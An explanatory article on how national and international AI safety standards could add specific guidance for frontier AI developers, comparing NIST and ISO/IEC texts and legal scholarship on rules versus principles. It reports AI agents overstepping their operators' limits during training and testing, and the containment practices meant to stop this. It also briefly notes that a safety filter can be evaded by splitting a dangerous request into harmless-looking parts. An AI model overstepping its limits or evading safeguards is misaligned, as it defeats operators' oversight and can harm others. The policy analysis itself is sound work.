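# Updating national AI safety standards from general principles to specific guidance for advanced AI systems

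## What AI safety standards are and who writes them

An AI safety standard is a published text of agreed requirements or recommendations for developing, testing and running artificial intelligence so that it does less harm. Most such standards are general. They are meant for any organisation with any AI system, from a bank that scores loan applications to a hospital that sorts X-rays, and they set broad duties to assess the risks, test the system and keep people in control of it. Since 2023, governments and standards bodies have begun to add guidance for the much smaller group of developers who build the most capable systems. These developers need details that general standards leave out, such as which dangerous abilities to test a new model for and what test result should delay its release.

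A document can serve as an AI safety standard even if it is titled a "framework", "code of practice", "guidelines" or "key practices".

A standard differs from a law in who makes it and what happens to those who ignore it. A legislature passes a law, everyone within its scope has to obey, and a court or an agency can punish a breach. A standard is voluntary unless something else makes it binding, such as a contract or a statute that refers to it. A regulator's guidance is closer to law, because the regulator uses it to explain how it interprets a statute it enforces. A company's own safety policy is further from law than a standard is, because the company writes the policy about itself and largely decides alone when to change it, whereas a standard comes from outside any single company and applies the same text to its competitors.

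Most of the documents that matter here are labelled voluntary, meaning the publisher claims no power to punish organisations that don't follow them. Duties from other sources still apply. On 16 October 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published ten voluntary practices with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The practices cover AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with software tools and little supervision) that overstep their operators' limits during training or testing. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the agencies ask developers to meet any legal reporting duties that already apply to them, including reporting cyber incidents to CISA. They also ask developers to share details of these oversteps and of near-misses with NIST and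 the NSA, but this is optional. A voluntary text can gain force later if a customer, lawmaker or court takes it up.

### Three kinds of text

A management-system standard covers how an organisation sets policy, assigns duties, keeps records and reviews itself, but not how well its products must perform. The international example for AI is ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023 by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which work together on information technology. In the current edition of their Directives, the rulebook for their committees, ISO/IEC (2026) require a separate justification from anyone who proposes a management-system standard. They also prescribe a common structure, so a company already working to the standards on quality or information security will find the chapters in a familiar order.

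A risk framework gives an organisation a method for finding, weighing and reducing the risks of what it builds or uses. The best known is NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, also from 2023, which NIST (2026) describes as a way to better manage AI's risks "to individuals, organizations, and society". NIST also writes profiles, which apply a framework to one technology, sector or kind of risk. Its draft Cyber AI Profile, for instance, builds on NIST's existing cybersecurity framework. Mondaq's *NIST Issues Preliminary Draft Of Cyber AI Profile* explains that the draft adds AI-specific considerations under each of that framework's six functions (govern, identify, protect, detect, respond, recover) and gives each item a priority from one to three.

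Technical specifications and test methods deal with the system itself or with how people measure it. One NIST document defines terms for attacks on machine-learning systems and the defences against them. Another, NIST AI 800-3, covers the statistics of testing language models. According to NIST's summary, it argues that test results are sounder when evaluators state which statistical model they use to analyse them. At ISO, however, a "Technical Specification", with capitals, is a type of publication, whatever its subject. A committee can issue one when the market needs a text before a full International Standard is ready.

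All three kinds of document require testing, but they cover different parts of it. A management-system standard requires a company to show that it has a testing procedure and someone responsible for it. A company uses a risk framework to decide which risks to test for and what to do about the results. Only a test method specifies which test to run, under what conditions, and how to report the score. A company could therefore comply fully with a management-system standard while running tests that would miss a dangerous ability.

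### Who writes them, and by what stages

NIST, part of the US Department of Commerce, does measurement work and publishes guidance but does not regulate AI companies. Its Information Technology Laboratory and a centre for the most advanced commercial systems share most of its work on AI. The centre's page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, lists among its tasks helping industry to develop "voluntary standards" and making "voluntary agreements" with developers, under which it tests models for risks in cybersecurity, biology and chemical weapons. In May 2026, under an earlier name, CAISSI signed such agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, as Edwards (2026) reported in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*. Its testers had access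 that few writers of general standards have had. Developers often gave them versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, so that they could see what the models were able to do.

Government departments also publish their own standards. Australia's industry department issued the Voluntary AI Safety Standard in 2024, and the British Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published a code of practice on the cyber security of AI in 2025. The European Commission instead brought in independent experts to draft the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, also published in 2025. Companies can use that code to show that they comply with a law, the AI Act.

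International standards on AI come mostly from a joint ISO and IEC committee called ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42. According to ISO, the committee was created in 2017 and its secretariat is the American National Standards Institute. Its members are national standards bodies, one for each country, and they cast the votes. Other organisations, including the European Commission, the OECD, Consumers International and the Partnership on AI, have liaison status, which lets them see the committee's documents but not vote. Those in the highest liaison category can also propose new work and send experts.

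A NIST document usually begins with a workshop or a concept paper. NIST then publishes a draft, takes public comments, revises, sometimes publishes a second draft, and issues the final text when it judges the work ready, without a vote. The Cyber AI Profile appeared as a preliminary draft on 16 December 2025 with 45 days for comment, and an initial public draft was to follow. A project on how to identify and authorise AI agents drew more than 600 responses to its concept paper of February 2026. By late October it had produced ten design principles, with a practical guide still to come, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. NIST can also move faster. It held a workshop on AI incidents in May 2026 and published the ten practices about five months later, in October, after members of a NIST consortium had given feedback.

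An ISO standard must pass more stages. A national body or another authorised proposer submits a proposal, and the countries that take part in the committee normally have 12 weeks to vote. The proposal needs two-thirds of the votes cast, and in larger committees at least five countries must also promise experts. Those experts write a working draft, and ISO stresses that they act as individuals, not delegates. The committee usually then comments on a "committee draft" for at least eight weeks. Next, an enquiry draft goes to all ISO members for 12 weeks. It passes if two-thirds of the committee's participating countries are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. According to 2024 course material from Standards Norway, the text then goes straight to publication unless the committee's leaders want another ballot on a final draft.

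The normal periods for voting and comment add up to 32 weeks, not counting the time spent writing. ISO and IEC automatically cancel a project that has not reached the approval stage after 36 months, but they allow one extension of up to a year, so a standard can take three years or more under the rules. Revision is also slow. *Standards at a glance*, a British guide from the AI Standards Hub, says that standards bodies generally review a text at least once every five years, and that AI standards are likely to need attention more often.

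International standards take longer to write, but World Trade Organization rules give them a special status. Governments that regulate a product are normally supposed to start from them, so a text from SC 42 can shape law in countries that had no part in drafting it. NIST's guidance has no such status, and the agency's priorities can shift with the administration in Washington. But NIST can respond to a new kind of incident within the same year, which probably matters more for guidance on systems that change every few months.

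### Frontier systems, and why the general standards came first

A frontier system is a general-purpose AI model or agent that matches or exceeds the most capable ones available. "General-purpose" means that the same system can write software, answer questions on chemistry and plan a long piece of work, where an older system might only have recognised faces. The definition is relative, so a model that was at the frontier two years ago may be ordinary now. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes the main audience for the October 2026 practices as organisations that train or evaluate agents on long tasks with limited human supervision. Only a few companies do that with the most capable models, while millions of organisations use AI in some form.

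Work on the general standards began well before such systems existed. By December 2020, almost two years before the public release of ChatGPT, SC 42 had 31 participating countries, six published standards and 22 more in development, according to an archived ISO page. Most AI products of the time did one job, such as ranking job applicants or flagging suspicious payments, and people worried about biased decisions, errors nobody could explain, and misuse of personal data. Committee members in 2020 had no practical reason to ask whether a product might help an amateur make a weapon, or might itself break into another company's network during a test. Much of the work behind the NIST framework also predates ChatGPT. Congress asked for the framework before ChatGPT's release, and NIST published it a few weeks after.

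There was also a good reason to keep the texts general. A standard that 31 countries have to accept, and that a hospital and a software firm should both be able to use, will tend to state aims and leave the means open. The literature on regulation calls a requirement of that sort a principle. A specific requirement names the act, the measure, the method or the limit. Here is one of each on the same subject, the second adapted from the October practices:

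- Operators should keep AI agents within the bounds of their assigned tasks.
- Operators should let an agent reach only those network addresses that are on a strict list of approved ones, and should send all of that traffic through a monitored gateway.

### Changing names in American documents

American AI standards documents refer to the same centre by three names. The Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and placed it inside NIST. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The wiki page *US AI Safety Institute*, from the EA Crux Project, gives the same dates. Dropping "safety" from the name reflected a partial change in outlook. ASME's *Commerce Department Launches New Center to Guide AI Standards and Security* quotes the department's complaint that censorship and regulation had been presented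 as national security, and its promise that "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards." The centre continued to test frontier models. By mid-October 2026 it had become CAISSI, its present name. NIST did not relabel the old work, so a draft on the misuse of powerful models may carry the first name, a model evaluation from the spring of 2026 the second, and the October practices the third.

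The latest change follows from an executive order that President Trump signed on 29 September 2026, which directed federal agencies to write "super intelligence" and "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" and "AI" in their letters, websites, reports and policy documents. AI researchers have long used "superintelligence" to mean a system that outdoes people at practically every mental task, and Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* warned of confusion for that reason.

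The order defines "super intelligence" as the technologies that an existing federal statute covers under "artificial intelligence", according to the full text printed in the Hindustan Times article *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*. The statute covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals people have set, such as a program that scores loan applications. "SI" in a NIST document therefore means the same as "AI" and doesn't imply that superhuman systems exist.

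Both sets of terms will be in use for some time. Agencies do not have to change documents they issued before the order, and Dickey notes in *AI by any other name?* that legal definitions stay the same for now. By 30 September, NIST's main page on the subject was titled *Super intelligence*, but the AI Risk Management Framework listed there kept its name. Some accounts of the October practices call the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 the "SI Action Plan". Trump also gave his science adviser 60 days to propose a new statutory definition that reflects the abilities of today's most advanced systems. If Congress adopted a narrower definition of that kind, "SI" could come to mean something different from "AI", and the scope of an American document would then depend partly on its date.

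## Deciding how specific each requirement should be

Anyone updating a general standard for frontier developers has to decide how specific to make each requirement. NIST's October advice to let an agent reach only approved network addresses is useful because an engineer can carry it out and an auditor can check it. But advice this precise may also be wrong, or become outdated when the technology changes. Legal scholars have debated this trade-off for decades in areas as far from AI as pilot retirement and bank chartering, and much of their reasoning applies to AI standards too.

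### Specificity, legal force, and results or methods

When people call a requirement strict or loose, they may mean any of three independent properties: how detailed it is, whether it is mandatory, and whether it specifies a result or a method.

How specific a requirement is and whether it is legally binding are separate questions. The October practices are detailed but voluntary, and a body with no power to bind anyone can still write precise guidance. Turning a vague voluntary text into law doesn't make it clearer. A court could punish a company under a statute ordering developers to make their systems "safe and secure", even though the statute would include almost no detail about what that requires. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024), a handbook chapter on regulating frontier AI, sets legal force aside and discusses only how specific a requirement should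 be and who should make it specific.

People often confuse how specific a requirement is with whether it prescribes a method, but a requirement can be specific about either a method or a result. For example, a standard could require that no more than one in a thousand attempts to talk a model out of its safeguards succeed (the figure is invented), and let the developer choose how to achieve that. It could instead require developers to filter every message users send, which prescribes a method without setting a result. Some scholars treat "outcome-based" regulation as little more than another name for principle-based regulation, as Schuett and colleagues note, while others distinguish the two. The distinction matters when drafting a standard, because an assessor can check a numerical result as easily as a method if there is a trustworthy way to measure it.

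### One requirement at four levels

The table below shows four ways to word a duty to test a model for dangerous capabilities before release. The first two follow versions that Schuett and colleagues sketch. The other two, including their figures, are invented.

| Level | Wording | What the developer can do | What the assessor can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Aim only | Use adequate methods to test the system before release. | Pick any test, and argue afterwards that it was adequate. | Confirm that some testing took place, then form a personal view of "adequate". |
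| 2. Aim and subjects | Before release, test for abilities that could help people make biological or chemical weapons or attack computer networks. Involve independent testers and take the results into account. | See what to test for and whom to involve, but still choose the tests, the effort and the pass mark. | Spot a missing subject or a missing outside tester, but not fault a feeble test. |
| 3. Acts and records | Test the model with its safeguards switched off and with the tools a skilled attacker would have. Before testing, write down the result that would delay release. Let an outside tester repeat the work, and keep the records for five years. | Plan the staff, time and access needed, while still choosing the tests and the limit. | Compare each act with the records, and catch a release that broke the developer's own limit. A limit set too high is harder to challenge. |
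| 4. Named test and limit | Run version 3 of test set T with safeguards switched off, ten attempts per task. If the model completes 20% or more of the tasks, apply the safeguards in Annex B before release. | Predict the verdict before any assessor arrives, or tune the model to score 19%. | Rerun the test and get nearly the same answer, with no ground to object if T misses the real danger. |

The step from level 2 to level 3 probably brings the most benefit for the least effort. Level 3 still leaves the scientific judgement to the developer, but a company that has to write down its limit before it sees the results can't easily change it afterwards. At level 4 the standards body makes that judgement instead, so the requirement's usefulness depends on the quality of test set T.

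*The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules*, a 1983 law article by Diver, offers three criteria for comparing such wordings. A rule is transparent if all its readers understand its words in the same way, accessible if they can apply it without much effort, and congruent if following it produces what its author wanted. Diver's example is a regulator who thinks pilots should retire once the expected cost of the accidents they might cause exceeds the cost of replacing them. The regulator could ban anyone aged 60 or over from flying commercially, as the American rule did at the time. Everyone understands that rule, but it grounds fit pilots and may leave some unfit younger ones flying. A ban on pilots who pose an "unreasonable risk" sounds closer to the aim, but people will interpret it in very different ways. Or the regulator could publish tables that combine age, experience, blood pressure,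 eyesight and many other factors. Those might sort pilots accurately, but they would be slow to use.

Diver doubts that any fourth version can escape the trade-off. If the regulator exempts "reasonably healthy" sixty-year-olds, someone has to define healthy. A list of the factors that make a risk unreasonable adds little unless it also gives their weights. Level 2 has the same weakness. Naming the subjects of the tests helps, but developers must take the results into account without knowing how much a bad result should count.

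He also describes an experiment that a standards body could run on a draft, asking a sample of the intended readers to apply the text to hypothetical cases. The body would measure congruence by the share of answers that match what the drafters wanted, transparency by how much the readers agree, and accessibility by how long they take. Diver regarded these as expensive stand-ins for the real qualities. But a frontier standard has a small audience, and even a dozen assessors working through invented cases might show a drafting committee that its readers disagree about what "adequate" means.

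### When precision pays for itself

*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) gives an economic argument for choosing between specific rules and general principles. It uses "standard" in the legal sense of a vague command such as "drive at a reasonable speed", which writers on AI regulation call a principle. A rule takes more work to write than a principle, because regulators have to find out in advance what people should do, but it takes less work to apply, because each person who uses it doesn't have to work that out again. So the choice depends partly on how often people will use the text.

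The core of this fits in one line:

*number of assessments needed to break even = extra drafting cost ÷ saving per assessment*

In an invented example, a specific version of the testing requirement would cost 2 million dollars more to draft than a vague one, because the drafters must hire experts and try out the tests. Each assessment of a model would then cost 50,000 dollars less, because the developer and assessor would no longer argue about what counts as adequate. The savings would cover the extra drafting cost after 40 assessments, or two years if frontier developers together put 20 models a year through the process.

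The text may not stay useful for two years. If new models make the tests obsolete after 18 months, only 30 assessments will have been done, saving 1.5 million dollars, and the body will have lost half a million dollars by being precise. A rule that sometimes fits badly would also reduce the saving. If needless tests or missed dangers cost an average of 20,000 dollars more per assessment than under the vague version, the net saving falls to 30,000 dollars per assessment, and breaking even takes 67 assessments, or more than three years. However, a second edition may be much cheaper than the first. If revising the tests costs 500,000 dollars and restores the full saving, the revision pays for itself after ten assessments, or half a year.

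This simple model seems to give the wrong answer for general standards because it leaves out the differences between users. With 1,000 assessments a year, it implies that the same extra drafting would save as much effort as it took in about two weeks, which would make general standards the most precise of all. In practice they aren't, because one precise sentence seldom suits both a hospital and a bank. Drafters would have to repeat the work for each kind of user, and the saving would disappear wherever the sentence fitted badly. Frontier developers are few, but they do similar work and face similar dangers, so precise drafting for them is more worthwhile than their number suggests.

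The model leaves out an effect that Kaplow considers important. People are more likely to act on content they can read beforehand than on content that a court supplies later. For a frontier AI model, this effect could outweigh the cost of drafting. An assessor may correctly decide in June that the testing in March was inadequate, but by then the developer has already released the model. If the developer has also published the weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), nobody can recall them.

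Kaplow's later encyclopedia entry, *General Characteristics of Rules* (2012), separates how finely a law distinguishes between kinds of behaviour from when somebody supplies that detail. An assessor applying "adequate methods" may draw distinctions as fine as any in level 4. The vague wording only postpones those distinctions, and another assessor may later draw different ones.

### The procedure of Schuett and colleagues

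In their chapter on frontier AI, Schuett and colleagues start from the familiar merits and faults of each approach. A specific rule tells a developer in advance what it may do, lets a regulator verify compliance fairly cheaply, and formally treats every company the same. But whoever writes the rule has to know which behaviour is right. A rule usually catches some harmless cases and misses some harmful ones, and it gives companies little reason to invent a better safeguard. Some companies will just tick boxes or look for loopholes. The chapter gives the example of Volkswagen, which sold diesel cars that passed their emissions tests but polluted far more on the road.

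A principle can work even when nobody knows the best practice. It puts the burden of finding one on companies, which usually know more than the regulator, and it lasts longer than a specific rule. But companies are less certain about what is required, the regulator has more room to be arbitrary, and enforcement requires judgement in every case. Cautious companies may do more than they need to, while bold ones do too little. It can also be unclear who is responsible, because the regulator did not say what to do and the company can claim it interpreted the principle in good faith.

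Their procedure treats the two approaches as ends of a spectrum and picks a point for each requirement separately. It begins by setting a ceiling on specificity, with four questions:

- How well do people understand the risk? Experts should be able to trace the chain of events that leads to harm, and broadly agree on it, before anyone writes a highly specific rule against it.
- Is it clear which behaviour would reduce the risk? If good practice differs between companies or changes every few months, a principle is safer.
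- How much does legal certainty matter, compared with other aims such as reducing risk? The more it matters, the stronger the case for detail.
- How far do the companies' own interests match the aim? Companies that want what the public wants can have more freedom. If they don't, the text should be more specific or the supervision closer.

Drafters then decide whether the legislature, a regulator or a standards body should supply the detail. They should choose a body that has the expertise and information and can change the text quickly enough. They should also consider the body's own interests. If company staff dominate a standards committee, the regulator should keep more of the drafting and hand over important details only if it can supervise the committee or take the work back.

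Schuett and colleagues expect detail to increase from statute to regulation to voluntary standard, and they say that highly abstract standards are rare. The general AI standards, ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST framework, are exceptions. They are voluntary but abstract, so a lawmaker who refers to one of them for detail will not find much.

The chapter then applies the procedure to nine safety practices, which the British government had listed before the AI Safety Summit of November 2023.

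| Practice | How specific for now | Who should supply the detail | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability scaling policies (company plans that tie safeguards to what a model can do) | Rather abstract | Companies, with regulators overseeing their policies | Experts disagree about which safeguards suit which abilities |
| Model evaluations and red-teaming (testing by simulated attack) | Rather abstract, even in voluntary standards | Companies | The science is young, and developers know best how to bring out their own models' abilities |
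| Reporting on models and sharing information | Quite specific | Regulators | The useful categories are fairly clear, and companies have reasons to hold back |
| Security controls, including protection of model weights | In the middle | Regulators and standards bodies, with national security experts | Security agencies know a lot already, but attacks on AI are still changing |
| Channels for reporting vulnerabilities | Fairly specific for ordinary software flaws, less so for flaws in models | Regulators for software; standards bodies and companies for models | Software firms have long run such schemes, but often nobody knows how to fix a model |
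| Identifiers of AI-generated material | Rather specific, but more abstract for AI agents | Standards bodies, drawing on company expertise | Other fields already have standards to adapt |
| Research on AI risks | Rather abstract, with more detail on access for outside researchers | Governments outline topics; researchers choose methods | People disagree about which research matters most |
| Preventing and monitoring misuse | Quite abstract | Standards bodies set objectives; companies choose techniques | The best techniques will change |
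| Controls and audits of training data | Quite abstract | Standards bodies recommend practices but should not be expected to find every problem | Outsiders often can't see the data, and its risks are poorly understood |

They call the framework a coarse tool and say they are unsure where many of the practices belong. Still, they tend to allow detail where an older field has already tried something similar, or where the duty is mainly to hand over information. For capability tests, they would stop at roughly level 2 of the example above, even in a voluntary standard.

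Overall, they advise policymakers to start by requiring companies to follow high-level principles, such as keeping risks at an acceptable level, and to set rules only where good ones already exist. They also want regulators and independent experts to watch closely how companies comply. That oversight might include requiring a safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough) before a release, or even placing officials in the developers' offices. Governments should urgently build the expertise to judge whether companies are complying. The requirements should become more specific as good practice emerges.

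Regulation does not always become more specific over time. American nuclear regulators began with detailed rules and moved towards principles from the 1990s, as it became clear that the rules were burdensome and had not prevented major accidents such as Three Mile Island. Schuett and colleagues point out the important difference that the nuclear regulators began with more expertise than the industry.

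A body that publishes voluntary standards can't simply adopt the first part of this advice, because the principles are supposed to come with officials who can demand information and correct a company's practice. NIST and ISO have no such powers over developers. A voluntary standard that starts with principles but has no supervision has the proposal's flexibility without its main protection. That seems a good reason for such bodies to write somewhat more specific requirements than the chapter recommends, so that a customer or an outside auditor can check compliance without a regulator's powers.

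### The seven assumptions in 2025 and 2026

The advice depends on seven assumptions. Schuett and colleagues concede that an approach relying more on rules might be better if some of them are false. Recent events are more relevant to some of these assumptions than to others.

1. *People understand the risks from frontier systems poorly, and the risks change quickly.* This still looks right. Agents that overstep their limits, the subject of the October practices, had no heading of their own among the nine practices of 2023.
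2. *Many safety practices are new and unproven.* This remains true of capability tests, for which NIST is still publishing basic advice on statistics. It is less true of containing agents, since lists of approved addresses and monitored gateways are ordinary tools of network security.
3. *Frontier developers are best placed to invent safety practices.* There is little direct evidence either way. Government agencies published the October practices, but writing a practice down is different from inventing it.
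4. *The developers' incentives differ from the public interest.* Several companies have agreed to government testing that no law required, which counts against the most pessimistic version. They can also withdraw, and they decide for themselves whether to share details of near-misses. It would be rash to drop the assumption on this evidence.
5. *Regulators have limited expertise and access to information.* This one has weakened most, at least in the United States. The centre at NIST has by now run dozens of evaluations, with access that outsiders rarely get. But it is not a regulator, and developers grant that access voluntarily.
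6. *Regulators are better at judging company practices than at writing detailed rules.* For security, the October practices count against this, since the agencies produced a fairly concrete text within about five months. A quick text may still be a poor one, though, and it will take time to see whether these work.
7. *Frontier developers can cope with regulatory uncertainty.* The chapter has a handful of companies worth billions in mind, and for them the assumption is still plausible. The October practices are also meant for organisations that only evaluate agents. Some of those may be small, and a vague duty would cost them proportionally more.

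Together, these points support more detail on security and on containing agents than the chapter allowed in 2024. Government evaluators now know enough to describe what a serious capability test involves, so a standard could reasonably move from level 2 to level 3 on such tests. Level 4 still looks premature in most areas because the risks and the science of testing are both changing.

### Objections from both sides

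Critics' first complaint about specific requirements is that they encourage box-ticking. A developer with a list of forty compulsory tests may run all forty and look no further, even if its engineers have noticed a worrying ability that the tests don't cover. The usual remedy is to keep a principle alongside the rules. *Forms and Paradoxes of Principles Based Regulation* (Black, 2008) argues that principles need detailed rules under them in some areas, and that detailed rules need principles to stop companies exploiting the gaps between them. The standard could therefore add a duty to investigate any other serious danger that the developer has reason to suspect. Assessors will find this duty harder to apply than the tests, but it stops developers from treating the list as complete.

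Obsolescence is a harder objection to answer because, as the break-even calculation shows, some precise texts will not last long enough to justify the effort of writing them. But the parts of a requirement age at different speeds. A named test set may become too easy within a year, while the duty to write down a limit before testing should outlast many generations of models. Drafters can be precise about the durable parts and put the short-lived ones where they can be replaced without reopening the whole text.

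A third complaint is that specific requirements entrench the habits of the leading companies. Drafters naturally look at what the largest developers already do. Once a standard prescribes those practices, a newcomer with a different design has to imitate them, and nobody gains much by finding a better method. A standard can reduce this problem by accepting any alternative that achieves the same result. But as Diver's example of the pilots shows, an exception for "equivalent" methods makes the requirement vague again. The clause has to specify who judges equivalence and what evidence they need, and even then companies whose methods are already in the text will keep some advantage.

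The main objection to vague requirements, such as those at level 1, is that they let a developer choose its own test, set the pass mark and declare that it has passed. Defenders of principles reply that uncertainty may make companies more careful, and Black does find that firms often behave conservatively when they can't tell what enforcers will accept. But that reply depends on there being an enforcer, since a company has much less to fear from misreading a voluntary principle.

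British financial regulation before the 2008 crisis is the best-known trial of the principle-based approach. The Financial Services Authority (FSA) asked firms to meet broad principles, such as treating customers fairly, and in April 2007 published a paper on how it would rely on them more. The idea was fashionable, and the US Treasury Secretary recommended moving towards the British model. Within about a year of the FSA's paper, the Northern Rock bank had failed and a parliamentary committee had found a "substantial failure of regulation". *The Rise, Fall and Fate of Principles Based Regulation* (Black, 2010) describes how people who had seen principles as the solution came to blame them as light-touch regulation that trusted firms too much. The FSA relabelled its approach "outcome based regulation".

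The case shows that principles can fail badly when a regulator relies on firms to behave responsibly and does not check closely enough, but not that detailed rules would have prevented the crisis. Black observes that rule-based regulation did not do particularly well either. The FSA also never relied purely on principles, since its handbook still ran to several thousand pages. And the parliamentary committee criticized how the FSA decided which firms to supervise most closely, not how it worded its requirements.

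Black argues that officials may use a rulebook very differently from how it looks on paper, and this applies to AI standards too. A regulator can apply detailed rules flexibly, or interpret principles so rigidly that they become a box-ticking exercise. If it punishes every small mistake, firms will demand detailed rules to protect themselves, and the principles will not last. She thinks principles work only where the regulator and firms already trust each other, the regulator makes its goals clear, and firms want to do more than the minimum. The FSA also had extensive enforcement powers to back up its principles. A developer that adopts a vague voluntary AI standard today is supervised less under it than a British bank was in 2007.

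## Finding what the general standards leave open

Before drafters decide how specific to make a requirement, they need to know what the general standard already contains. They can find out with a gap check, which compares the existing text with a list of what the new guidance has to cover. They should write the list first, so that the old text doesn't influence what goes on it. For each item, they note the number of the closest clause and mark the item as explicit, implied or absent. NIST recommends a similar exercise in its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), in which an organisation can describe how it manages AI risks now (its current profile) and how it would like to (its target profile), and then plan how to close the gaps.

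### What guidance for frontier systems has to contain

Most of the nine items below also appear in the recommendations for future standards in *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025), which compares developers' own safety policies with older risk standards. The item on model weights comes from the British government's 2023 list, and the one on agents comes from the October practices.

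1. The systems covered. A developer has to know before training starts whether the stricter duties will apply to its next model, and a hospital with a scheduling tool has to know that they won't apply to it.
2. Risk thresholds: levels of capability or risk, fixed in advance, at which stated safeguards become necessary. Like the written limit in the testing example, they make it harder for a company to move the line once it has seen its results.
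3. Capability evaluations, the tests for dangerous abilities discussed above. Nobody can read these abilities off the design of a general-purpose model, because they emerge in training.
4. Safeguards, and tests of them. A filter may stop a blunt request for a nerve agent and fail when someone splits the request into ten harmless-looking questions.
5. Security of the model weights. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's filters and monitoring.
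6. Limits on agents. An agent with network access can do damage during training or testing, before anyone has considered a release.
7. Incident reporting. Only a few companies run these systems, so a near-miss at one of them teaches the others nothing unless the company reports it.
8. Outside assessment. The developer earns money from a release, which makes it a poor sole judge of whether its tests were good enough.
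9. Conditions for stopping or delaying. A threshold has little effect if the company can cross it and carry on as planned.

### The clauses and controls of ISO/IEC 42001

ISO/IEC 42001, formally ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2023), has ten clauses. The first three cover scope, references and definitions, and the other seven set requirements. Clause 4 requires an organisation to assess its circumstances and decide which of its activities its AI management system will cover. Clause 5 requires top management to set an AI policy and assign responsibilities. Clause 6 covers planning, clause 7 covers staff, skills and documents, and clause 8 covers carrying out the plans. Clause 9 requires monitoring, internal audits and management reviews, and clause 10 requires the organisation to correct failures and keep improving.

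Clause 6 is the most important for a gap check. It requires the organisation to set criteria that separate acceptable from unacceptable risks, assess the possible consequences for itself, individuals and societies, and estimate how likely each risk is. The organisation must then choose ways to reduce the risks and have the designated management accept those that remain. A separate impact assessment must consider foreseeable misuse as well as intended use. The clause deliberately leaves the methods open. According to the introduction, the document "avoids specific guidance on management processes", and organisations can take methods from other standards or their own experience.

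Annex A lists controls, which ISO/IEC define broadly as measures that maintain or modify a risk, so both written policies and technical barriers count. The controls cover topics such as responsible development, data quality, suppliers and event logs, and Annex B gives guidance on each one under a matching number. A company can exclude a control, for example because its own risk assessment found it unnecessary, and can add controls of its own. It records the controls it needs in a "statement of applicability", which justifies each inclusion and exclusion.

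A company that wants a certificate hires a certification body, since ISO and IEC do not certify anyone. The certification body's auditors compare the company's documents and practice with the requirements. A certificate means that the company's management system met those requirements within the certificate's stated scope, but it does not establish that any particular model is safe or has passed a test.

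### The four functions of the NIST framework

NIST organises its framework into four functions. GOVERN covers policies, responsibilities and culture across the organisation. MAP covers the context of a particular system, including its purpose and whom it could affect. MEASURE covers the testing and tracking of risks, and MANAGE covers what the organisation does about them. The functions divide into 19 categories and 72 subcategories, each worded as an outcome. MAP 1.5, for example, reads in full: "Organizational risk tolerances are determined and documented." A company could satisfy it with one sentence in a policy document, however much risk the company chose to accept.

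NIST deliberately does not prescribe a risk tolerance in its AI Risk Management Framework, because the acceptable level of risk depends on the application and may change over time. Under the framework, organisations should follow their sector's existing rules on risk tolerance, or define a reasonable level themselves if there are none. They may also choose among the framework's subcategories according to their resources, so two companies can both claim to use it after doing quite different things.

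### Marking the two texts against the list

In the table below, "explicit" means that the text names the subject and calls for action on it. "Implied" means that a clause covers the subject in broader terms, so that a careful developer would probably reach the item by following it. "Absent" covers everything else. A looser rule would find every item in both texts, since both require an organisation to deal with its risks, and any danger is a risk. The titles of the ISO/IEC controls come from a crosswalk in which NIST matched its subcategories to the final draft of ISO/IEC 42001.

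| Item | ISO/IEC 42001:2023 | NIST AI RMF 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | Absent. The organisation sets its own scope (4.3), with no category for the most capable systems. | Absent. MAP 2.1 concerns a system's tasks and methods, not how capable it is. |
| Risk thresholds | Implied. The organisation sets its own criteria for acceptable risk (6.1.1). | Implied. The organisation sets its tolerance (MAP 1.5) and keeps remaining risk within it (MEASURE 2.6). |
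| Capability evaluations | Implied. Risk assessment (6.1.2), foreseeable misuse (6.1.4), and a control on verification and validation (A.6.2.4). | Implied. Regular evaluation for safety risks (MEASURE 2.6). |
| Safeguards and tests of them | Explicit. Choice of controls (6.1.3) and a plan to evaluate whether the actions work (6.1.1). | Explicit. Planned responses to serious risks (MANAGE 1.3) and regular checks on controls (MEASURE 1.2). |
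| Security of model weights | Implied. The introduction lists security as a concern, and a control covers alignment with other policies (A.2.3). | Implied. Evaluation of security (MEASURE 2.7), with the theft of models named as a concern (section 3.3). |
| Limits on agents | Absent. The nearest controls concern monitoring (A.6.2.6) and event logs (A.6.2.8). | Implied. Human oversight (MAP 3.5) and ways to disengage or deactivate a system (MANAGE 2.4). |
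| Incident reporting | Explicit. Communication of incidents (A.8.4). | Explicit. Communication to those affected, and tracking of incidents (MANAGE 4.3). |
| Outside assessment | Absent for the AI system itself. Internal audits (9.2) cover the management system. | Explicit, but optional. Internal experts who did not build the system will also do (MEASURE 1.3). |
| Stopping or delaying | Implied. Management has to approve the remaining risks (6.1.3). | Explicit. Development and deployment should cease while risk is unacceptable (section 1.2.3); see also MANAGE 1.1. |

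The ISO/IEC standard covers two of the nine items explicitly, implies four and omits three. The NIST framework covers four explicitly, implies four and omits one. Another reader might classify a few items differently, especially the implied ones, so drafters should have at least two people mark the texts separately and then discuss the items on which they differ. If two careful readers classify a clause differently, assessors are likely to disagree about it too.

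The only item missing from both texts is a distinction between frontier systems and all other AI systems. Both bodies left it out deliberately because they were writing for organisations of every kind. Without it, drafters can't give frontier systems their own duties without also applying them to systems such as a bank's loan software, where they would be absurd.

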